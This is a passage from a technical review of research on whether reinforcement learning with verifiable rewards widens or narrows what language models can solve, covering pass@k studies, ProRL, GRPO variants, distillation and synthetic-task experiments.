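| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

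In every row, the starting model had also solved at least 98% of the questions the trained model solved, and losses outnumbered gains. Sampling luck would produce some gains and losses even if training had changed nothing, but in roughly equal numbers, not 48 gains and 175 losses. The last row is less convincing, because chance alone would often split 39 questions 16 to 23.

Extra attempts may not recover the solutions a model loses in RL training. On a puzzle task that asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. ProRL reached 30% after two attempts and was still at 30% after 1,024, by which point the starting model had reached 40%.

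Wu and colleagues also prove that under the ideal policy with a KL penalty, correct responses become more probable on every question, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts rises for every k. A policy that only reweighted each prompt's responses by their rewards could therefore never fall behind its starting model at large k. Real models do fall behind, so something other than this reweighting must have lowered the success rate on some questions.

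The likely cause is shared weights. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three small models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over four tests, pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps. Before training, they had collected four responses to each training prompt from the starting model. They found that updates on other problems lowered the probability of the correct responses, and did so faster as training went on. They call this effect negative interference.

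A model that has become less likely to produce its old solutions to a problem may still solve it just as often with a different correct solution. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run. Pairs with a larger drop in the probability of earlier correct solutions to the test problems also had a larger drop in pass@128.

Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in prose. Before training, prose was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva. GRPO often rewarded prose, so the models came to use it almost everywhere, and their results on Minerva fell. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern "winner-take-all". The problems that a model already solves often supply most of the successes that GRPO learns from, and a habit that works on them spreads to problems where it doesn't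 work.

The usual KL penalty does little to prevent this, which may be why it did not help Yue and colleagues. It averages over the new policy's responses, so a solution that the new policy has almost stopped giving barely affects it. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the direction of the penalty, which penalizes the model for forgetting the starting model's responses. They also trained only on problems that the model fails when it always picks the most probable token. With this method, called SELF, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on the 2025 AIME problems at the largest budget, against 67.6% for the starting model and 58.6% after GRPO. On Minerva the figures were 71.7%, 66.9% and 60.7%. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed close to GRPO's. SELF did not beat the starting model everywhere (it was about two points behind on Minerva for the smallest model), but it also trained the model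 on its own rollouts, so such training does not have to shrink coverage as much as GRPO did.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the checkers behind all these counts look only at the final answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct one, and a language model guesses much better than that. At large k, a model can therefore score well through varied guessing as well as good reasoning.

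Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the models' correct answers came from sound reasoning. On GSM8K, they took the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and looked for at least one sound solution to each. They found one for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME24, they first discarded 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess. The base model had solved seven of the remaining hard problems. One of these was ambiguous, and five of the other six had a sound solution. The trained model had solved six, and four had a sound solution. So the base model did give genuine solutions to problems it rarely solved, but a difference of one problem on each benchmark is much too small to show which model covers more.

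The pass@k curves also crossed on coding problems. A program that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess, so guessing cannot account for the whole effect.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to measure sound reasoning at scale. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution three times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all verdicts to be favourable.

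Their examples include correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. One AIME problem considers every rhombus whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin, and asks for the greatest number that is always less than the square of one diagonal. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, placed the crossing point of the diagonals away from the origin, and still got the right answer, 480. In another solution, it used a wrong formula for the volume of a tetrahedron, set up a determinant with wrong entries, skipped the rest of the calculation and gave the correct number.

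Wen and colleagues confirmed that the 32-billion-parameter base model catches up with its DAPO-trained version on ordinary pass@k. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result deserves more weight because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, a test of 40 easier competition problems, because the base model solved these problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement over the base model. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers prepared it poorly for physics questions with free-form answers.

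The reversal covers one pair of models on two sets of 30 problems, and it depends on an automatic judge whose instructions list missing steps as an error. Wu and colleagues found that the same base model's solutions averaged about 1,400 tokens across five tests, and the DAPO model's about 5,000. The judge may therefore fail a short solution with the right idea but pass a longer one, which would favour the trained model. But Wu and colleagues also found that training made the DAPO model's final answers much less varied, so it has fewer chances to be right by luck. That supports the view that ordinary pass@k overstates the base model's ability.

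Even if one accepts the reversal, it mainly challenges the claim that training narrows what a model can do. The explanation that Wen and colleagues give for the gain is itself a form of reweighting. Let p be the probability that a response's reasoning is correct, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after faulty reasoning. They show that in large groups GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of

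(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is about 1.46, and faulty reasoning gets about −0.36. Correct reasoning therefore gains as long as it leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. The theorem explains why a sound argument would displace a lucky one that the model also gives, but it is silent about arguments that the model never samples.

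### What zero successes can show

Wen and colleagues labelled a training question hard if none of 64 sampled responses was correct. The share of correct answers to these questions also grew during training. This doesn't prove that training reached answers the base model couldn't produce, because 64 failures are weak evidence that the model can't answer a question correctly.

Suppose the true success rate is p and k independent attempts have all failed. The chance of that is (1 − p)ᵏ. The largest p that still makes the failures at least 5% likely satisfies (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, which gives

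p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. Researchers can thus say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/k. For 64 failures the exact bound is 4.6%. A question with that success rate would yield at least one success in a group of 16 rollouts, the group size in the original DAPO run, more than half the time. Many of the "hard" questions may have been well within reach of ordinary GRPO.

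The bound falls as the number of failures grows, but it never reaches zero. It is 2.3% after 128 failures, 1.2% after 256 and 0.037% after 8,192. Getting it below one in a million takes about three million failures.

Wu and colleagues found that the apparent limit of ProRL's starting model kept rising as the model got more attempts. On questions about dice probabilities, it solved none in four attempts per question, 2% in eight, 48% in 1,024 and all of them in 8,192. On colouring graphs with 20 vertices, it solved no question in two attempts and 90% in 4,096. Wu and colleagues class the graph task as one where ProRL expanded what the model could solve, because ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. With a few times more attempts, they might well have classed it as reweighting.

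The bound applies to every row of their table. On a gained question, the starting model failed thousands of times, so its success rate was probably below a few hundredths or tenths of one per cent. A lost question gives the same information about the trained model. Neither shows that training created or removed a solution. A solution that a model finds once in 8,192 attempts counts as present in the test but would almost never appear in training, since a group of eight rollouts has a 0.1% chance of containing it. When Yue and colleagues report that the base model "already" solves a problem at k = 1,024, they are giving it more attempts than any critic in training gets on a single false claim.

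### Distillation, and how much of the claim stands

Oat-Zero's pass@k fell below that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at large k. The limited capacity of a 7-billion-parameter network does not explain this, because Yue and colleagues also tested a version of the same base model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model. That distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested.

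Distillation trained the network on solutions written by a stronger model, while reinforcement learning trained it only on its own. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement, because the two models differed in their training data and in much else. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a single dataset for both methods. After fine-tuning on example solutions, the model solved at least as many problems at k = 256 as the base model on all six tests. After reinforcement learning with DAPO, it solved fewer than the base model on four of them. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. For a critic, the equivalent of fine-tuning would be training on example debates in which someone else supplies the argument from 341.

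These findings apply only to the methods, models and sampling budgets tested. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematics and code, RLVR mostly raised the probability of solutions the starting model could already produce. The gains at the first attempt came largely on problems the starting model could already solve given hundreds or thousands of tries. The studies do not establish the much stronger claim that training adds no new reasoning, because they measured perplexity on only two problems and a finite number of failures cannot show that a model would never succeed. The narrowing at large k is common, but its size depends on the training method, and in mathematics part of it is probably due to correct answers reached by luck.

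Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes reinforcement learning workable for language models but also limits what it can find. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, could start from scratch because each position has a limited number of legal moves. The space of possible texts is so much larger that a language model without pretraining would hardly ever earn a reward. A pretrained model does earn rewards, but its rollouts stay close to what it already tends to write, and those that stray are mostly nonsense and earn nothing. Yue and colleagues left open whether training at a larger scale would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

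## Does longer training take a model past its starting point?

Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall during a GRPO run of 450 steps. In May 2025, a month after their paper, NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* that such runs stop too early. As Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, researchers often end training after a few hundred steps, which is too soon for a model to explore and acquire new ways of reasoning. In July, NVIDIA described its training recipe in detail in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). If NVIDIA is right, a critic that has not found 341 after 450 steps might still find it after 3,000.

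NVIDIA started its run from a small distilled model rather than a base model. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned this 1.5-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by the much stronger R1.

### How to keep a long run going

NVIDIA trained on about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in math, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming tasks and 10,000 instruction-following tasks. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of about 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The reward on a programming task was the share of tests passed, and puzzle answers could also earn partial credit. Partial credit helps on hard prompts because GRPO can still compare better and worse attempts when no rollout in the group fully succeeds.

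The main obstacle to a long run is that the model's choices of the next token become less varied. Entropy measures this variety as −Σ p log p over the possible tokens, and it is zero when the model always picks the same one. Under plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The rollouts in a group then resemble each other, so comparing them teaches the model little.

NVIDIA took several measures against this. It sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.2, because a run at 0.6 became unstable and scored worse on AIME 2024. It skipped prompts on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed. GRPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to limit how far a single update can move the model, and NVIDIA set the clipping range at 0.8 to 1.4 so that unlikely tokens had more room to rise in probability. It also added a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0001.

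Even a small penalty eventually holds the model back, because it keeps pulling toward the reference model. From time to time, NVIDIA therefore made the current model the new reference and restarted the optimizer. The formula for the best policy under a penalty shows what this does. If training reaches the optimum, the policy π₁ is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). With π₁ as the new reference, the next optimum is proportional to

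π₁ × exp(r/β), which is proportional to π₀ × exp(2r/β),

and after m rounds the exponent is m × r/β. A refutation with a starting probability of one in a million, a reward of 1 and β = 0.1 ends the first round at 2.2%, as before, but it ends the second at 99.8%. Resets thus remove the cutoff below which a penalty keeps refutations rare. They do nothing to get the refutation sampled in the first place.

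The training consisted of eight consecutive runs, with changes between them. Extending the first run made scores on competitive programming problems collapse, and a reset restored progress. Later, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, so NVIDIA penalized responses that did not end properly. It then raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32, and in the last run it doubled the length limit to 16,000 tokens. The training therefore differed from the shorter runs in several ways besides step count.

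Even the step count is uncertain. *Scaling Up RL* mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps" and a total of about 16,000 GPU-hours, which would leave less than ten minutes of one GPU for each step. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives 3,000 steps for the second version of the model, and the continued training it reports took about 16 GPU-hours per step. A few thousand steps is therefore more plausible.

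### What the gains measure

NVIDIA reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles over the starting model. These are gains in average accuracy on a single attempt, or in average score where a puzzle gives partial credit. NVIDIA does not say whether they are percentage points or relative increases, and elsewhere in the report it gives the mathematics gain as 15.7%.

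The 54.8% gain on puzzles is almost certainly in percentage points. Liu and colleagues report that the second version of the model averaged 61.3% on puzzles. If the first version did about as well, the starting model would have scored near 40% if the gain was relative and near 6% if it was in points. The lower score fits better because the starting model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles. For mathematics, the same calculation gives a starting score of 54% for a relative gain and 47% for a gain in points, both of which are plausible. But NVIDIA lists the gains together, so the natural reading is that they are all in points.

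NVIDIA found that the starting model scored low on puzzles partly because it consistently wrote its answers in the box notation used for mathematics, although the prompts asked for answer tags. After training, it did well on the easier puzzles but often made no real progress on harder ones, including games and grid puzzles. NVIDIA suspects that it lacked the necessary skills or background knowledge. An unknown share of the 54.8 points therefore comes from learning the answer format.

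Also scoring answers under a lenient rule can separate gains in reasoning from gains in formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for a run that had apparently reached a plateau. Another 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper calls a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger formatting effect. The paper also tested 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always picking the most probable token, solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29.

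A critic could improve in the same way, by learning to present a counterexample in the form that judges accept. It would then win debates using only refutations it already had.

### ProRL's lead with thousands of attempts

In response to the pass@k studies, *ProRL* argues that a base model catches up only where pretraining has already made it strong, as in mathematics, and that reinforcement learning can add a good deal where the base model seldom succeeds. *Scaling Up RL* includes no test with many attempts, but Wu and colleagues tested the trained models with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle, using puzzles that *ProRL* had singled out as hard for the starting model. Several members of Wu's team also worked on *ProRL*.

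ProRL's lead disappeared on most of these tasks as the number of attempts grew. On a hard form of graph colouring, ProRL solved 96% of puzzles on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts on three tasks: a one-dimensional grid puzzle, the planning puzzle BoxNet, and colouring graphs with 20 vertices. On three others, including the leg-counting puzzle, the starting model overtook ProRL.

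The 48 questions that only the second version of ProRL solved are few, but they fit the direction of *ProRL*'s argument. Of these, 39 were outside mathematics, where they made up 3.6% of the questions that version solved. The other nine made up 0.7% of those it solved in mathematics.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training had improved the model's reasoning on the questions it gained. They measured how well each model predicted solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, it had lower perplexity (better prediction) than the starting model, at 1.28 against 1.41 for R1's solutions and 1.38 against 1.65 for Claude's. On the questions ProRL had lost, its perplexity was higher. This makes it less likely that the gained questions were lucky guesses, though average perplexity doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce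 the decisive step.

A larger k could still shrink the remaining lead. But a solution that the starting model misses in thousands of attempts would almost never turn up in a critic's training. If longer training on many kinds of puzzle makes that solution common, the critic gains something useful even if the starting model could have produced it eventually.

### Larger models without distillation

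A more serious objection is that ProRL started from a distilled model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that distillation can widen the range of solutions a model can reach, whereas reinforcement learning without outside exploration mainly reweights what the model samples. ProRL may therefore have strengthened skills that the model had learned from R1's solutions but rarely used. Runs that begin from a true base model avoid this problem.

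In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems for only 200 steps. In mathematics, pass@1 mostly rose and pass@1,024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeds, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. After the same training, Gemma 3 12B also solved more BoxNet puzzles within 1,024 attempts, although its pass@1 fell.

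The training data contained no BoxNet puzzles, so the models cannot have learned the procedure for solving them from rewards on that task. Mathematics training may still have taught general habits, such as writing longer answers. Long training isn't required, because 200 steps were enough to produce this result. A low success rate at the start seems to matter more than the length of training.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at how the models solved problems. They took 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions and had a language model group the solutions by strategy, counting exhaustive search and algebraic reduction, for example, as different. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base model responses compared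 every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is faster.

Sixteen failures are weak evidence of absence, since they are compatible with a probability of up to 17%. Cheng and colleagues themselves explain the change as a shift among strategies the model already has. In their simplified model, the probability of strategy z on a new prompt x′ after training is proportional to

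π₀(z | x′) × Π [π(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ).

The product runs over the training prompts xᵢ, and c(x′, xᵢ) measures how much the new prompt overlaps with each one in the model's internal features. Suppose training makes a patient search for counterexamples ten times more likely on three prompts, each with an overlap of 0.5 with the question about primes. The strategy's weight on the question about primes then grows by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, even though the model was never rewarded on that question. By the same formula, training can also suppress a strategy that the new prompt needs, if the rewards on the training prompts favored something else.

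Much larger models show a similar early gain. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), from Renmin University of China and the technology company Ant Group, trained base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that discovery comes before sharpening, but they do not state which model the curve shows. Part of the early rise may have a simpler explanation. The base models seldom wrote out step-by-step solutions, so training first had to teach them to do so, and the limit on response length began at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps.

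Longer training did not make up for the smaller model's size. The larger model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one was still at 72% after 5,200. But when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller base model on solutions from a model that had been through the first stage of reinforcement learning, it scored 86%. The smaller network was evidently capable of the skill, but training on its own rollouts had not produced it.

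### More rollouts instead of more steps

Longer training can help with harder problems. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that the training needed grows with the depth of reasoning according to a power law, so each doubling of depth multiplies the training needed by the same factor. ProRL improved little after about 3,000 steps. To test whether the number of rollouts per prompt was the cause, Liu and colleagues continued the training with 512 rollouts instead of 16.

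| Continued training | Rollouts per prompt | Hours | Mathematics | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (3,000 steps) | 16 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 more steps | 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 134 more steps | 512 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 191 more steps | 512 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The run with 512 rollouts did better in slightly less time, but its average advantage in pass@1 was only a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 test problems and about 140 hours of training for each method. Liu and colleagues call the plateau an artifact of too little exploration. However, these scores all come from single attempts, so they cannot show whether the model solved problems it could not solve before.

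Their theoretical argument concerns the total probability of correct responses. In a single simplified update, sampled responses always raise this total, while unsampled ones may raise or lower it. With N rollouts, the expected influence of an unsampled response with probability p is proportional to p²(1 − p)ᴺ, where (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that the response goes unsampled. For p = 0.01, this chance falls from 0.85 with 16 rollouts to 0.006 with 512. For a one-in-a-million response, it is still 0.9995 with 512 rollouts, but the response has negligible influence on the total because p² is tiny. The total can therefore grow steadily while the rare response's probability stays where it was.

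Going from 16 to 512 rollouts would help the critic most with moderately rare refutations. A refutation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear in 40% of groups instead of 1.6%. Even at 512 rollouts, training discarded 38% of the samples because the attempts at a prompt had either all succeeded or all failed. On some benchmarks neither method improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may be too few for the harder problems.

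### Does coverage shrink before it grows?

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the pass@k studies with *ProRL* by attributing their results to different stages of training. At first, they argue, the model reinforces solutions it already finds often, and coverage shrinks. Once the probability of those solutions approaches 1, it can hardly rise further, and a rare but better solution can overtake them if the model samples it.

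They demonstrate this with three actions. One is common and earns a moderate reward, another is rare and earns a higher one, and the last earns nothing. The common action rises first, and later the rare one replaces it. The example depends on the rare action having the higher reward. In ordinary RLVR, two correct solutions both earn 1. When the common solution has taken over, nearly every group consists of successes, all advantages are zero, and the rare solution gains nothing. (Yao and colleagues justify the unequal rewards by pointing to the weights that correct for changes in the model between sampling and updating.)

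Debate fits their example better than mathematics does, because arguments can differ in how often they persuade a judge. Training still rewards a critic that has settled on a vague complaint for switching to the argument from 341 if that argument wins more often, but the switch can be very slow and requires the critic to sample the argument occasionally.

Yao and colleagues tracked entropy over the course of training on real models, but not pass@k. Entropy collapsed under standard GRPO. It fell and then rose again in variants that either limited updates at the level of whole responses or learned only from below-average responses. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on only below-average responses solved 20 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model and the model trained with standard GRPO each solved 14.

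Most studies that did measure coverage during training found a different order. Wu and colleagues saw coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rise at intermediate checkpoints, then end below its starting level. The decline that Nguyen and colleagues found continued to the end of training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the 7,500-problem MATH training set. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

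Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model already solves. As a problem's success rate p rises, its pass@k increases at the rate k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero and less than one trillionth when p is 1/8. So once a model solves a problem in one in eight rollouts, more training on it cannot noticeably improve its pass@256 but can still disturb other solutions. By the end of the run, 64% of the groups had seven or eight successes.

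A falling average can therefore hide real gains. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable early in training, but more of the previously solvable problems stopped being solved. Some of these gains and losses must be sampling luck. In a more telling experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Those updates could only make failed responses less likely, which does little for a single prompt, so updates on some problems presumably helped with others through the shared weights.

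### New mathematics from frontier systems

In 2026, the strongest AI systems solved open mathematical problems, but without a published comparison with their base models, these results do not show what reinforcement learning added. Commercial systems combine pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they may make many attempts at one problem. Suppose a base model would find a certain proof once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. In 10,000 attempts, the trained system is almost certain to find the proof, while the base model has a 1% chance. Reweighting what the base model can already produce would therefore be enough to yield a new theorem. Tang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot invent a proof technique that is absent from the pretraining data, though their experiments do not test this. A direct test would give the base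 model the same open problems, help with the answer format and as many attempts as is practical, then check every proof by machine.

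## Can training reach answers that the starting model never gave in testing?

Several groups have tested directly for new abilities by building tasks that the starting model fails and then training it on them. They invented functions, a programming language and a grammar that do not appear in pretraining text, so the model cannot have memorised the solutions. Before training, the model's measured success rate was zero or close to it. These experiments cannot prove that the starting model would never have succeeded, but they can show whether training reaches answers that its rollouts would almost never contain, as it must for a critic to find 341.

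### How a rare answer comes within the sampling budget

Suppose an answer takes six steps, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.1 if it got the earlier ones right. It gets the whole answer right with probability 0.1⁶, or once in a million attempts, so it will almost never produce the answer during training. If training on other problems raises the probability of each step to 0.5, the probability of the whole answer becomes 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. A fivefold increase at each step makes the whole answer 5⁶ = 15,625 times as likely.

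| Probability of each step | Probability of the whole answer | Chance that 16 rollouts include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 15,625 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,372 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 64 | 22% |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 8.5 | 87% |

Training can improve the individual steps before the model ever samples the whole answer, for example by ordering tasks from short to long. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.1, it solves a problem that needs only two of the steps once in 100 attempts on average, and a group of 16 rollouts includes a success 15% of the time. GRPO reinforces those successes. If the model uses the same steps in longer problems, the updated weights also make three-step problems easier, then four-step problems, and so on.

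Partial credit is another way. If the reward is the share of the six steps that are right, 47% of rollouts earn some reward even when the model has only a 0.1 chance of getting each step right. This figure assumes that the model can get a later step right after missing an earlier one. Almost every group of 16 rollouts then contains the unequal rewards that GRPO needs.

Neither method helps much if the starting model almost never produces one of the steps. If five steps each have probability 0.9 and the sixth has probability one in a million, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.6 in a million.

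### Learning to nest functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on short problems carries over to long ones. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. The function func_16 deletes any letter that repeats the one before it, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another function adds a reversed copy of the string to the end. Applying func_16 first turns "tihess" into "tihessehit", while the opposite order gives "tihesehit". To solve such problems, a model has to know what each function does and apply them in the right order.

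Yuan and colleagues first taught the functions to the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model solved problems that used one function while it could see the code, and they fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of its correct solutions with the code removed from the prompts. After that, it saw only the functions' names. They then ran reinforcement learning on problems that nested two functions, with 16 rollouts per prompt, no KL penalty and a reward that depended only on whether the final string was correct. The test problems used functions the model had been taught but that were left out of the reinforcement learning.

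Accuracy on problems with three nested functions rose from about 5% to about 30%, and with four from 1% to 15%, although no problem in this stage of training nested more than two. A model trained only on single functions reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% with two and near zero with three or more. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct responses. A model trained this way on the same two-function problems reached 15% with two functions and never more than 2.6% with three, while reinforcement learning reached 64% and 27%.

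The pass@k curves depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts (k) grew, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at roughly a thousand. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies trained and tested on problems that the starting model could already solve, so reinforcement learning provided little incentive to learn anything new.

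The starting model could often solve the two-function training problems given enough attempts, so training had successes to reinforce. Its success rate was near zero only on the longer test problems.

The starting model's mistakes are also consistent with reinforcement learning partly restoring an ability that the base model already had. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's failures ignored the nesting altogether. After training on two-function problems, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were slips in applying a single function. Llama's pretraining text must have included a lot of code with nested function calls, but fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function answers may have taught the model to ignore nesting. Testing the original Llama on nested problems, with the code in view, would help show whether reinforcement learning restored an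 old ability or taught a new one.

The skill carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of Countdown and of the string functions, and it solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had the same training on strings but no fine-tuning on Countdown failed completely. Practice in combining skills therefore helped only when the model already had the basic skills for the task.

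### Partial credit first, then pass or fail

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) started from a harder position. It introduced a set of programming problems called DELTA, part of which adapts the 2010 browser game Manufactoria. In the game, robots carry strips of coloured tape, and the player designs a factory that accepts or rejects them. The factory has only two kinds of working part. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and a painter adds a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language. In the HAS family of problems, the factory must accept a tape exactly when it contains a given pattern, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR).

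The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. That is 12,800 failures, so its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. Training used 742 other problems from the same family, with 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt.

Rewarding only programs that passed every test achieved nothing, because no rollout ever earned the reward. When the reward was instead the share of tests passed, it rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. One possible reason is that partial credit can favour a useless program, since a program that rejects every tape passes every test in which rejection is the right answer.

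Sun and colleagues gave partial credit for a short warm-up and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They call this pattern grokking, after the sudden generalisation that some small networks show long after memorising their training data. With 768 rollouts per step, even a success rate of one in 10,000 yields a success about once every 13 steps. We would therefore expect a long plateau if successes were rare at first and training built on each one.

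One method solves every problem in the family, so a success on any prompt helps with the rest. Sun and colleagues print one response from before training and one from after. In both, the model plans to track how much of the pattern BRRR has appeared so far. The untrained model's factory rejects the tape as soon as a colour breaks the pattern, so it misses a BRRR that comes later. It also leaves out the keyword that declares each puller. The trained model's factory returns to an earlier stage of the match and keeps reading. In this example, the untrained model already had the general plan, and training supplied a correct way to carry it out and some of the notation.

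The same delayed jump also appeared when Sun and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS. To shorten the plateau before the jump, they tried putting earlier successes back into training, which made the jump come sooner but slowed the learning after it. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump come sooner, but made training less stable.

### Checking every step the model invents

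Neither of these experiments could establish exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on data they generated. The data came from a grammar with rules such as b → dff, which replaces a symbol with a longer string. During pretraining, the model saw long chains of single replacements in both directions. In RL, it had to shrink a string back to the one symbol it came from within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

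The harder problems need more single replacements than fit into 256 tokens, so the model must find valid shortcuts. If the rules let ae shrink to c and bc shrink to a, then bae can shrink to a in one step. No such combined step appeared in pretraining. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After training with GRPO, it reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. A program could check every step because the grammar is known, and a growing share of the new shortcuts were valid. The model first improved at single replacements. Shortcuts started becoming more common after about 5,000 iterations and overtook single replacements at around 12,500.

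This too depended on easier problems. Sixty per cent of the training set came from the easiest level, where the step-by-step solution fits within the limit. Shortcuts also emerged only when the pretraining data had grouped single replacements into longer reductions that training could compress.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also explain why rejection fine-tuning does worse, which may apply to the string functions too. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and that some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of the rollouts that contain the step gives

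√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

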